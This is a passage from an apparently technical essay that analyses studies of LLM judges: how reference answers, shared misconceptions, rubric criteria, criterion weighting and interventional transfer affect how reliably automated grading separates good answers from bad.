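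Five of the six models also served as judges. They graded without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. Each judge had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate those it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders (Cohen's kappa) when it chose between a correct and an incorrect response.

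| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Most of GPT-4o's trouble with these pairs came from not knowing the answer, because the human-written reference raised its agreement on them from 0.30 to 0.83. If the responses were simply harder to grade, whatever the judge knew, the reference would not have helped so much. Agreement also rose for the other four judges on the questions they had got wrong, from between −0.08 and 0.39 without a reference to between 0.56 and 0.92 with a human-written one. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a small model with human references, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better than GPT-4o without references.

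An average over all the questions would hide much of this. GPT-4o answered 139 of the 200 questions correctly, about 70%. If the same proportion of the pairs come from questions it answered correctly, its average agreement would be roughly 0.64 without a reference and 0.65 with its own answer as the reference. Showing GPT-4o its own answer would seem to make almost no difference, even though it improved the verdicts on questions GPT-4o could answer and worsened them on the rest.

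A judge's average accuracy also depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on questions it can answer and 60% of the time on the rest. If it can answer 90% of the questions in a test, its accuracy is 91.5%. If it can answer only 30%, its accuracy falls to 70.5%. Someone who validates this judge on old, familiar questions and then uses it on research problems will trust it far too much.

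All the models in this experiment date from 2024. Current models can answer many more questions of this kind, but people also test them on harder questions. The experiment may also understate the gap, because Krumdick and colleagues classified each question by a single answer from the judge but took its verdict from the majority of five runs. Some of the questions it "could not answer" may therefore be ones it usually gets right.

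### Siding with the stronger model

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM judges rely on signs of quality. They asked eight open models to judge pairs of solutions to maths problems, ranging from primary school exercises to competition problems. The models had to say whether both solutions were correct, only one, or neither. When exactly one was correct, Llama 3.1 70B identified it in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the set of problems.

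These averages combine very different results. The judges' accuracy was sometimes close to 100% when the stronger of the two models had written the correct solution, but often below 20% when the weaker model had written it.

A judge can achieve fairly high average accuracy by always picking the stronger model's answer. Suppose one model solves 80% of problems and another 40%, and their successes are unrelated. In 100 problems, the stronger model alone will be right on 48 and the weaker model alone on 8. The judge will be right in 86% of these 56 cases, but wrong in all 8 where the weaker model is right. It will also rank the two models correctly. This is consistent with Stephan and colleagues' finding that the large judges consistently identified the better model despite many mistakes on individual solutions.

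However, the preference for stronger models doesn't prove that the judges were responding to style. Problems that only the weaker model gets right are unusual. Some may mislead strong models, including the judge, so a judge that solved the problem itself and compared answers would make the same errors. On others, the weaker model may have reached the right answer by luck, through reasoning that deserved to be rejected.

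Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate style from content in the first version of *From Calculation to Adjudication*. They swapped the final answers of the two solutions and left the reasoning unchanged. Four judges of that time kept their original verdict in 71% to 79% of cases. In another test, the researchers replaced every number with an X, and the judges kept their verdict in 45% to 63% of cases. Excluding responses with no usable verdict, the shares are 77% to 86% for swapped answers and 55% to 68% for hidden numbers, compared with 50% for a judge that chose at random.

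Stephan and colleagues took both results as evidence that judges rely heavily on writing style. Swapping the answers is weak evidence for this, because the sound solution is still sound up to its last line, so a judge that checks steps also has reason to keep its verdict. Hiding the numbers is a better test, but a reader can still see whether a solution divides where it should multiply, and the judges were prompted to look only at the reasoning. Also, not much more than half of the verdicts stayed the same.

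In the 2025 version, a simple classifier given only sequences of parts of speech predicted about 70% of the judges' verdicts. The judges may still have been assessing correctness, since correct and incorrect solutions may themselves differ in style.

Newer results suggest that the best judges no longer depend on recognising which answer came from a stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly perfect on JudgeBench, where one model writes both answers in a pair, so the model's general style can't reveal the correct one. Llama 3.3 70B, which is closer to the judges that Stephan and colleagues tested, does much worse. But this design also means that JudgeBench can't show whether a current judge still favours the stronger model's answer when it is uncertain. A test of this could use pairs written by different models and report the judge's accuracy separately for those in which the weaker model is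 right.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do by replacing correct references with false ones. They took about 3,450 questions from four factual question-and-answer datasets and prepared two sentences for each, one giving the true answer and one giving the false answer. The judge had to say whether a sentence agreed with the reference it was shown, so when the reference was false, the false sentence counted as correct.

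Some false references were random answers of the same type, and others were plausible alternatives written by GPT-5. For example, the true answer to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Shere Khan, and the random replacement was Bing Russell. A judge received the reference "Bing Russell" and a sentence that named Bing Russell, but it reasoned that the correct answer should be Shere Khan and marked the sentence incorrect.

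The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the effect was largest. The last two models are trained to reason at length before they answer.

| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
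| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

With random false references, GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of the sentences that matched the reference and 14.5% of those that contradicted it, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a sentence agreed with the reference. GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the matching sentences and 8.2% of the contradicting ones.

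Lee and colleagues go too far in concluding that all the judges are vulnerable, since GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four collections. They also found that larger models were not reliably better. Training in reasoning seems to matter more than size, judging by the two versions of Qwen3 30B. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning was no substitute for this training. On SciQ, it reduced the loss caused by plausible references from 22.0 to 17.8 points but increased the loss caused by random ones from 48.7 to 66.2. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss caused by random references to 34.1 points.

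The judge's prior beliefs explain much of the effect. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell more when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Judges followed the reference more readily on quickly changing facts, which is reassuring for one common case, where the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

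Whether a judge is wrong to overrule a reference answer depends on what the judge is for. It is reasonable for a judge to reject "Bing Russell" as the reference answer to a question about *The Jungle Book*. But the user may have information the judge lacks, such as a company's current refund policy, and then the judge has to follow the reference even if it looks wrong.

In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges mostly followed false references. People edited the human-written references so that each led to a wrong result. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with the human graders was 0.69 with the original references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. Even a reference taken from a different question lowered agreement less, to 0.50. Occasionally a judge noticed the error and graded correctly, but more often it rejected correct responses because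 they differed from the reference.

The two studies are compatible if judges overrule a reference mainly when they are confident of the answer. They are probably more confident about Shere Khan than about an invented company's accounts. A wrong reference would then do the most harm where the judge knows least, because the judge is unlikely to notice the error.

A reference also helps a judge less when a task has many good solutions. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge a reference sequence of steps to help it assess plans for multi-step tasks. A plan that differs from the reference doesn't count as wrong if it is feasible and meets the requirements, so the judge has to work out for itself whether such a plan would succeed.

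### Mistakes the judge shares with the answering model

A judge that solves the question and compares its answer with the one it is grading will accept an incorrect answer if it makes the same mistake. This can happen by chance. On a question with four options, two models that each pick one of the three wrong options at random will pick the same one a third of the time. Models with similar training may agree far more often, because the same misconception leads both to the same option. Asking the same judge again doesn't help, and a second judge helps only if it has different misconceptions.

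Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models, and describe this as self-preference. A simpler explanation may be that the judges didn't know the answers. A judge's own incorrect responses are all to questions it got wrong, while other models' incorrect responses include many to questions it can answer. Lack of knowledge would therefore produce the same gap even if judges did not favour their own responses. A human-written reference narrowed the gap, which fits this explanation, though a reference might also reduce favouritism.

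Many automated systems have a model review its own output, and their developers may be reassured when the review agrees with the output. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) examined whether such agreement is a good sign. They asked each of ten models to produce something with a given property, then asked the same model whether the output had that property. For instance, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then had to solve the rewritten question.

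They compared this self-consistency with how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection confirmed by physicians. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam benchmark. In the fitted statistical model, a 0.1 increase in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

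A shared misconception would explain this, because a model that misunderstands when a patient needs urgent care will give incomplete advice and then approve it. But the evidence is thin. Although the study covers 440 combinations of model and medical concept, the relationship appears only in comparisons between its ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The association also became much weaker without one of the twelve consistency tests, the one on correct answers with incomplete reasons. Mancoridis and Hitzig add that a general tendency to say yes could be mistaken for consistency.

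The study undermines the assumption that a model's approval of its own answer shows that the answer is right, but it doesn't establish that consistency makes a model less safe. Using a judge from another company is better but only partly solves the problem, because different judges also tend to share mistakes.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

One can object that a judge can check a solution without being able to solve the problem. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes only one multiplication. If most tasks were like this, a judge's ability to answer the questions itself would matter little.

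An answer is easiest to check when it comes with something that proves it. One can substitute the solution of an equation back into the equation, look up a quotation in its source, or run a program. Some checks can prove an answer wrong but not right. Running program B on the list −3, −7 shows that it is wrong, but no single run can show that program A is right on every list. In such cases, confirming a reported fault is easier than establishing that there is none.

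A detailed proof or calculation lies somewhere in between, because a judge can check each step without having found the solution itself. Naik and colleagues' results support the objection here, since even their weakest judge, working without a reference, did far better than chance on Olympiad-level proofs. However, a judge can miss a gap if it would have made the same unjustified inference, and it can approve every line of a solution that answers the wrong question.

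Checking a short factual answer from memory is almost the same as working it out. "The charge for 2023 is $7,875" shows no steps to check, so a judge has to know the rule and do the calculation. Omissions are difficult for a similar reason, because a judge has to know that a warning belongs in medical advice to notice that it is missing.

The finance study gives the objection limited support. GPT-4o's agreement on questions it had got wrong was 0.30, which is low but above chance, so it could sometimes recognise a better response without having produced one. Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, scored −0.08 on such questions, no better than guessing. In the JudgeBench results on programming, models were better at solving problems than at choosing the correct program, which counts against the objection.

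Stephan and colleagues compared two ways of using a model as a judge. It can choose between two solutions, or it can solve the problem too, and the majority of the three answers decides. On average, choosing did not give better results than the majority vote for any of the four judges, and the vote was clearly better for two Qwen models. The models were from 2024, and voting requires final answers that a program can compare. Where voting is possible, it is worth trying before paying for a judge to review solutions.

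### Human references, machine references or none

Human-written references gave the highest agreement in Krumdick and colleagues' study, but each finance question with its answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. At that rate, 160 questions take about 160 hours, or about ten minutes for each of the 960 responses they were used to grade. The time per response falls with every further model tested on the same questions. The effort is modest for a benchmark that many people will use, but much harder to justify for questions that users ask once.

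Machine-written references are cheaper but need checking. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 GPT-4-written references that MT-Bench supplied for its maths and reasoning questions and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its verified answers worked almost as well as human-written ones as references, with an average agreement of 0.61 against 0.69 and overlapping margins of error. The researchers conclude that it is enough to verify a model's answers instead of writing new ones.

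This conclusion holds only where a model can supply a correct answer. GPT-4o can't provide reliable references for the 61 questions it got wrong, and those are the questions on which a judge of similar ability most needs a reference. A stronger model may be able to answer them, but someone still has to confirm its answers.

Unchecked machine references can make a judge's verdicts better or worse. Agreement was 0.61 with correct machine references, 0.46 with no references and 0.21 with wrong ones. If agreement falls linearly as the share of wrong references rises, using machine references does more harm than good once about 37% of them are wrong. This threshold is rough, because the margins of error are wide and people made the wrong references by editing good ones. Even below it, the errors will probably cluster in the hardest questions, so average agreement may improve while verdicts on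 those questions get worse.

It is reasonable to omit the reference answer when a program can check the response, or when the judge has been shown to answer similar questions correctly. The judge's own success rate on a sample of the questions is useful to know, and easy to measure once the sample has reliable labels. A reference adds little if the judge answers 95% of the sample correctly, but if it answers only half correctly, its verdicts on the questions it gets wrong deserve little trust. When a task has no single right answer, some evaluators use a rubric instead of a reference.

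These options can also be combined. The judge first answers each question without seeing the response it will grade, and a program or a person compares its answer with a reference answer written by a different company's model. Where the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and an expert should determine the correct answer before grading starts. The expert should also review a random sample of the questions on which they agree, because the two models may have made the same mistake.

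## Testing whether a rubric separates good answers from bad

A rubric gives the judge a list of criteria in place of a reference answer, and its score can mislead in two ways. The judge may misapply a criterion, such as by passing a medical answer that never states the dose the criterion requires. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly, but bad answers meet the criteria as often as good ones. Evaluators can detect the first problem by comparing the judge's verdict on each criterion with a person's, for good and bad answers alike. They can detect the second by comparing how often good and bad answers pass, using quality labels that don't come from the rubric.

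### Whether the judge applies each criterion correctly

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested the first of these with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 checks. Each check consists of an agent's work, one criterion, and a human label for whether the work meets the criterion. Of the checks, 1,615 use research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and the other 843 use logs of programming agents averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every check independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

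In one example, a user asks an agent to open a file and paste a secret key. The agent's hidden instructions forbid it from revealing such keys or mentioning this rule. The agent refuses but cites the rule. The criterion is whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answers yes because it assessed a related but more obvious matter, whether the agent kept the key secret.

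The table shows the balanced accuracy of five of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Research reports | Programming logs | Criteria on tool use in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% | 73.6% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% | not given |

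The best judges are about as accurate as the annotators, although the comparison favours the annotators. Where the two groups of annotators agreed, their shared label became the final one, so both were automatically counted as right. Only 145 of the 843 criteria for programming logs are unmet, so each judge's figure there has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. This makes the ranking on those logs less certain, and GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini may be due to chance.

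Judges made two kinds of error. They accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion, and they added requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. On programming logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini and Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient and Opus stayed strict. On average, any two judges shared only 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on logs. If these percentages are shared errors as a proportion of all errors either judge made, two judges that each err independently on 10% of checks would share about 5%. These judges share some errors, but a second judge could still correct many of the first one's.

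The number of criteria in each request and the strictness of the prompt also affect how well a judge does. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a programming log into one request, every judge they tested did worse, often by more than 10 points. Combining criteria made little difference on research reports. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These tests used only a fifth of the benchmark, which included about 30 unmet criteria for the logs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

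Real rubrics are probably harder to apply than the ones Peng and colleagues used, because they removed criteria that call for a subjective preference, combine several conditions or can't be checked from the material. One example is a demand for "the most up-to-date information" when no date is specified.

### How well one criterion separates the answers

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly may produce a useless score. The discrimination of a single criterion is

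*d* = share of good answers that pass it − share of bad answers that pass it.

A criterion's discrimination is Youden's J for a judge that bases its verdict on that criterion alone. In the example of programs A and B, three of the four criteria have a discrimination of 0 because both programs pass them. Only "right on lists of negative numbers" separates the two.

The judge's mistakes reduce the measured discrimination by a predictable amount. Suppose the judge recognises a met criterion with probability *a* and wrongly passes an unmet one with probability *f*, at the same rates for good and bad answers. Then

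measured *d* = (*a* − *f*) × true *d*.

A judge with a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, like GPT-5.4 on programming logs, has *a* − *f* = 0.79. With this judge, a criterion with a true discrimination of 0.45 would have a measured discrimination of 0.35. This loss is modest compared with the loss that averaging can cause.

Suppose 60% of good answers and 15% of bad ones pass one criterion, a gap of 0.45. The rubric also contains ten others that 90% of good answers and 88% of bad ones pass. With equal weights, good answers score 87.3% on average and bad ones 81.4%, so the gap in the rubric's score is

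(0.45 + 10 × 0.02) ÷ 11 = 0.06.

Part of this fall is harmless. If every answer passed the ten extra criteria, the gap would shrink to 0.04, but the answers would stay in the same order and a higher cut-off would separate them as well as before. The harm comes from random failures on the weak criteria, which can push a good answer below a bad one. If the verdicts are independent within each group of answers, the full rubric ranks answers less well than its best criterion, with an AUC of 0.66 for all eleven criteria compared with 0.725 for the first alone.

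Measuring *d* takes many answers. With 100 good and 100 bad ones, the 0.45 has a margin of error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from zero, and confirming it would take nearly 4,000 answers of each kind. This is harder for a rubric written for a single question, because its criteria don't apply to other questions and all the answers must be to that one. Where collecting that many is impractical, an evaluator can pool criteria of the same type, such as all those that require a warning, or measure only how often a good answer scores higher than a bad one on the whole rubric.

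### Weights, repetition and reversed signs

Unequal weights can undo the dilution. If the verdicts are independent, the best weight for a criterion is the logarithm of its odds ratio:

weight = ln [ *g*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*b*(1 − *g*)) ],

where *g* and *b* are the shares of good and bad answers that pass. This gives 2.14 for the strong criterion above and 0.20 for each weak one, or roughly ten to one. With those weights the AUC rises to 0.75, slightly better than the strong criterion on its own.

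Most rubrics weight criteria by importance, not by how well they separate good answers from bad. Nearly every answer may meet a vital criterion, such as not recommending a lethal dose. If all good answers and 98% of bad ones pass it, its discrimination is only 0.02, the same as for the weak criteria in the example. Yet any answer that fails it is bad, whereas failing one of the weak criteria makes an answer only 1.2 times as likely to be bad. A discrimination near zero is therefore not enough reason to delete a criterion.

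Such a criterion works better as a condition for passing than as a few points in an average. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, begins each rubric with such a condition. A spreadsheet fails immediately if, for example, it uses figures from the wrong fiscal period or contains only fixed values and no formulas.

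Repeating a criterion in other words unintentionally increases its weight. A rubric with the strong criterion and one about headings, which half of the good answers and half of the bad ones pass, has an AUC of 0.67. Adding a third criterion that restates the one about headings lowers the AUC to 0.61, because an answer that passes only the two heading criteria now scores higher than one that passes only the strong criterion.

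In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) found this problem in rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. In one conversation, a user in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Dhole gave the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions as examples, and it wrote twelve criteria. Four of them reward or penalise the same advice, to move quickly to a better-equipped facility, and two of those four account for 20 of the 57 points an answer can earn.

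Without examples, the model made a worse mistake on this question. It assigned −5 points to the criterion "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". An answer receives the points of every criterion it meets, so a safe answer loses 5. The rubric's other four negative criteria are reversed in the same way. The positive criteria total 17 points and the negative ones −17, so an answer that does everything right scores 0, while one that meets every positive criterion but does all five things it should avoid scores 17. The error may be common, because over 300 questions physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. Measuring *d* would reveal the error quickly, because a reversed criterion has negative discrimination.

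### What a rubric adds to a judge's verdict

A rubric can also help by directing the judge's attention, which can be tested by comparing the same judge with and without one. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*. They used GPT-4.1 to change one clinically important point in each of a set of HealthBench reference answers, for instance by removing a warning sign or adding unfounded reassurance. GPT-4.1 then judged each original against its altered version six times, three times in each order, and the majority decided whether the original had won.

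| Rubric | Original wins | Tie | Altered answer wins | AUC as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% | 0.794 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% | 0.920 |
| Written by GPT-4o for each question | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% | 0.975 |
| Written from retrieved medical sources | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 0.977 |

The last rubric comes from a pipeline that searches medical websites, breaks the results into single facts and checks a draft rubric against them. With this rubric, the judge detected twice the share of flaws that it detected without one. Whenever the two answers scored differently, the original scored higher. But they tied in more than 60% of pairs, which a reader who saw only the AUC of 0.977 would not suspect.

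The published AUC is hard to reconcile with so many ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rates give an AUC of 0.58 without a rubric and 0.69 with the best one. The discrepancy may arise because the published figure uses the average score difference over the six runs, which can be slightly above zero even when the majority vote is a tie. The win rates are the safer guide for anyone who has to act on the verdict.

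The study also shows that a rubric's similarity to an expert's is a poor guide to how well it separates good answers from bad. The general rubric covered 4% of the requirements in the physicians' rubrics and detected 27.8% of the flaws, while GPT-4o's rubrics covered 41% and detected 30.4%. A judge using a general criterion such as "gives safe advice" can catch a missing warning that the criterion doesn't mention, if the judge knows the warning is needed. Specific criteria supply that knowledge, but only for the points their author thought of.

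Dhole compared general and specific criteria more directly, using human-written criteria at three levels of detail: five that apply to every question, 37 that many questions share, and others written for a single question. Qwen judges preferred good answers to bad ones most often when they used the criteria written for a single question. With the general criteria, both answers often passed, and many comparisons ended in ties.

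The bad answers in this comparison make the specific rubrics look better than they might otherwise. Dhole produced them by asking a model to answer while satisfying rubrics from other, randomly chosen questions. These answers are likely to miss what the user needs and include things the user doesn't, and both faults are easy to detect with a rubric written for the question. The benefit of specific rubrics is smaller when the bad answers are near misses.

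For work with many parts, a rubric can bring an LLM judge's scores much closer to experts' scores. Krumdick and colleagues' tasks take a professional more than 18 hours on average, and their rubrics have up to 140 criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with experts' scores when it used the rubric, compared with 0.20 when it had only a coarse guideline for scoring from 0 to 100. However, someone without financial expertise wrote the coarse guideline, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dividing a task into criteria from the benefit of expert knowledge. The correlation of 0.62 is also imprecise. If it was calculated from the 20 agent-built spreadsheets that experts graded, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.25 to 0.83.

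Even with the rubric, the judge overrated the agents' work. Experts gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8% on ten tasks, while the judge gave them 87.5% and 83.0% on all 25. The gaps are approximate because the sets of tasks differ, but Krumdick and colleagues also found overrating when they compared the judge's grades with the experts'. Correlation can't detect this, because it stays the same if the judge adds 20 points to every score. The error matters when someone sets a pass mark. The experts concluded that six of Opus's ten spreadsheets would take less time to rebuild than to repair, which a reader wouldn't guess from an average of 83%.

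### Editing an answer for one rubric and scoring it on another

People who generate rubrics with a model usually compare them with an expert's, either by matching the wording of the criteria or by seeing whether both rubrics rank a set of answers alike. The results of both methods depend heavily on the choices of the person who sets them up. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026), the wording match was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 with one instruction to the comparing model and as low as 0.1 with another. Two rubrics can also rank answers alike even if improving an answer on one doesn't raise its score on the other, because strong models' answers may do better on both for unrelated reasons.

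Skalnes and colleagues therefore change the answers, a method they call interventional transfer. It works as follows.

1. Take a question and a model's answer, and have a judge apply both the generated rubric and the expert rubric.
2. Choose one of them as the target. Ask the model that wrote the answer to edit it as little as possible so that it passes every criterion of the target, or fails every one.
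3. Have the judge apply the other rubric to the edited answer.
4. Count how many of its criteria moved in the intended direction, as a share of those that could have moved.

For an edit meant to pass the target, the last step gives

*Q*⁺ = (criteria passed after the edit − criteria passed before) ÷ criteria failed before,

and for an edit meant to fail it,

*Q*⁻ = (criteria failed after the edit − criteria failed before) ÷ criteria passed before.

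Both use only the other rubric's criteria, added up over all questions. Suppose an answer passes six of an expert's ten criteria. If it passes seven after being edited to satisfy the generated rubric, *Q*⁺ is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. If it passes two after being edited to fail the generated rubric, *Q*⁻ is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%.

In the experiment, GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, answered 105 HealthBench questions. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each generated a rubric for every question. When Terra edited its answers to fail the expert rubric, they also failed 40% to 65% of the criteria they had previously passed on the generated rubrics. When it edited them to fail a generated rubric, they also failed 55% to 70% of the criteria they had previously passed on the expert rubric.

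Edits meant to pass a rubric had much less effect. Among the generated rubrics, only edits to pass Opus 5's brought a statistically significant gain on the expert rubric, equal to 11% of the failed criteria. Edits to pass Qwen's rubric brought no gain. Edits to pass the expert rubric brought a significant gain only on Qwen's rubric, and that gain did not differ significantly from the gains on the other two generated rubrics.

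Skalnes and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics are more useful for detecting that a system has got worse than as a target for improvement, such as a reward in training. Opus 5 wrote the best rubrics for use as targets, but DeepSeek's were better for detecting decline. They were about 10 percentage points more sensitive than the others when an answer got worse by the expert's standard.

### Other explanations for the difference

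The edits meant to fail a rubric may simply have done more damage than those meant to pass. On average, they shortened answers to 62% of their original length when the target was the expert rubric and to 42% when it was a generated one. They also changed 277 and 339 words, respectively, compared with 118 and 78 for the edits meant to pass. An answer that has lost more than half of its text will fail many criteria on any rubric. Deleting 58% of the text at random might make an answer fail a similar share of the expert's criteria. If so, the 55% to 70% would be weak evidence about whether the rubrics measure the same things.

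Editing answers for one criterion at a time is a better test, because the edits meant to fail a criterion left answers at 92% of their original length. When an answer passed a generated criterion and was edited to fail it, the edit also made the answer fail at least one expert criterion in 43% to 53% of cases. When an answer failed a generated criterion and was edited to pass it, its result on the expert rubric improved in only 13% to 18% of cases. Edits to fail a criterion therefore still affected expert results more often than edits to pass one, even when answers lost little text, although they also changed about twice as many words.

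Some of these effects may be random variation in the judge's verdicts. Suppose an answer fails five expert criteria, and each has a 3% chance of changing to a pass each time the judge rescores the answer. After an edit with no effect, the answer would still gain at least one criterion 14% of the time. A harmless edit, such as a paraphrase, would provide a baseline for how much the verdicts change by chance. Skalnes and colleagues cite an argument for such baselines in experiments with prompts, but their formula doesn't include one.

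The edits meant to pass the target rubric may also have failed to do so. The formula counts only what happens on the other rubric, so it can't distinguish a failed edit from a successful one that doesn't transfer. Scoring each edited answer on the target rubric as well would distinguish the two. A model told to change as little as possible may also add a sentence that satisfies a criterion's wording without giving the user what the criterion's author intended. *Q*⁺ counts the net change, so an edit that gains two expert criteria and loses two others scores zero.

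Another possible explanation, which Skalnes and colleagues suggest, is that the criteria an answer already meets have more in common with each other than the ones it fails. Their data fit this. On a scale from 0 to 9, generated criteria that the answers passed had a similarity of about 4.5 to the closest expert criterion, compared with about 3.5 for those the answers failed. Even within the expert rubrics, editing an answer to fail one criterion made it fail another in 53% of cases, while editing it to pass one made it pass another in only 29%. The explanations based on length and editing could also be true.

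The results also depend on the model that writes and edits the answers. The same pattern appeared with most of the other models that Skalnes and colleagues tried, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. Weaker answers also leave more room for improvement. Chen, Maiga and colleagues revised answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the help of generated rubrics, and the answers' average score on the physicians' rubrics rose from 59.0% to 68.2%, which is 22% of the possible gain. Revision without a rubric achieved 13% of the possible gain, so much of the improvement came from asking for a revision.

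It is also easy to detect that an answer has become much worse. The edited answers were meant to fail a whole rubric, whereas a near miss has only one fault. Scores from a generated rubric can drop sharply for the edited answers even if the rubric fails to catch most near misses.

### When the expert rubric is the standard

Interventional transfer measures whether two rubrics agree, so its usefulness depends on whether the expert rubric gives better answers higher scores. Skalnes and colleagues tested this by using the expert rubrics to score physicians' answers and bad answers produced by Dhole's method. The physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time. The other 40% includes ties. The test covered the 92 of 105 questions for which HealthBench has a physician's answer, so the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 69%.

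The bad answers in this test may not have been very bad. Skalnes and colleagues gave eight models an unrelated rubric to satisfy and compared the results with the models' ordinary answers. Qwen3-30B, the model that wrote the bad answers in this test, met 41% of the expert criteria when given the unrelated rubric, down from 58%. Several stronger models lost less, and the largest loss for any model was 37% of the criteria its ordinary answers had met. A competent reader would accept many of the answers in a test set made this way.

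The physicians' answers may also be poor by the rubrics' standard, since they earned only about 37% of the available points in Dhole's experiment. A short, sound reply to a patient can fail many criteria in a rubric that lists everything a complete answer might mention, while a model that writes at length will meet more of them. The rubric's score can't settle whether the longer answer is better for the patient, which is a medical question. The author's profession doesn't establish whether an answer is acceptable, so testing an expert rubric requires answers that other experts have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the rubric.

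### Rubrics that earn a reward for spreading scores

Criteria that every answer passes are useless for choosing between answers, so one approach is to train rubric writers to produce criteria that only some answers pass. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, include this in their training. They first train their models on 180,000 examples released by RubricHub, a project that builds rubrics automatically by turning coarse criteria into finer ones, and on 27,000 examples of their own. They then train the models on questions without labels. The model being trained writes eight rubrics for a question, another model writes one answer to suit each rubric, and every answer is scored against every valid rubric.

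The main reward goes to a rubric whose answer also scores well on the other rubrics. A smaller one is the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives to the answers. A third reward applies to each criterion. If a share *q* of the answers pass it, the reward is proportional to

√(*q*(1 − *q*)),

which is highest when half of them pass. The training also penalises criteria that produce the same pattern of passes and failures as others in the rubric, which discourages the repetition that Dhole found.

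None of these rewards uses a correctness label. Suppose four of the eight answers are correct and four are not.

| Answers that pass the criterion | Standard deviation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| All four correct ones and no others | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two correct and two incorrect ones | 0.5 | 0 |
| All four incorrect ones and no others | 0.5 | −1 |
| All eight | 0 | 0 |

The first three criteria get the same reward for spread. The second could be about bullet points or a summary and still divide the answers as sharply as a criterion about the decisive fact. The third would give credit for the error. A criterion needs a high standard deviation to separate correct answers from incorrect ones well, at least when the two are equally common, but a high standard deviation doesn't show what the criterion measures.

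In GenRubric, the spread rewards each have a weight of only 0.1, so the main reward should limit the harm. The main reward favours criteria that lead to answers that also score well on other rubrics, so a criterion about bullet points would help little unless the other rubrics share it. But they may well share it, because the same model writes all eight. If that model always leaves a drug interaction out of its rubrics, an answer that ignores the interaction will score well on every one.

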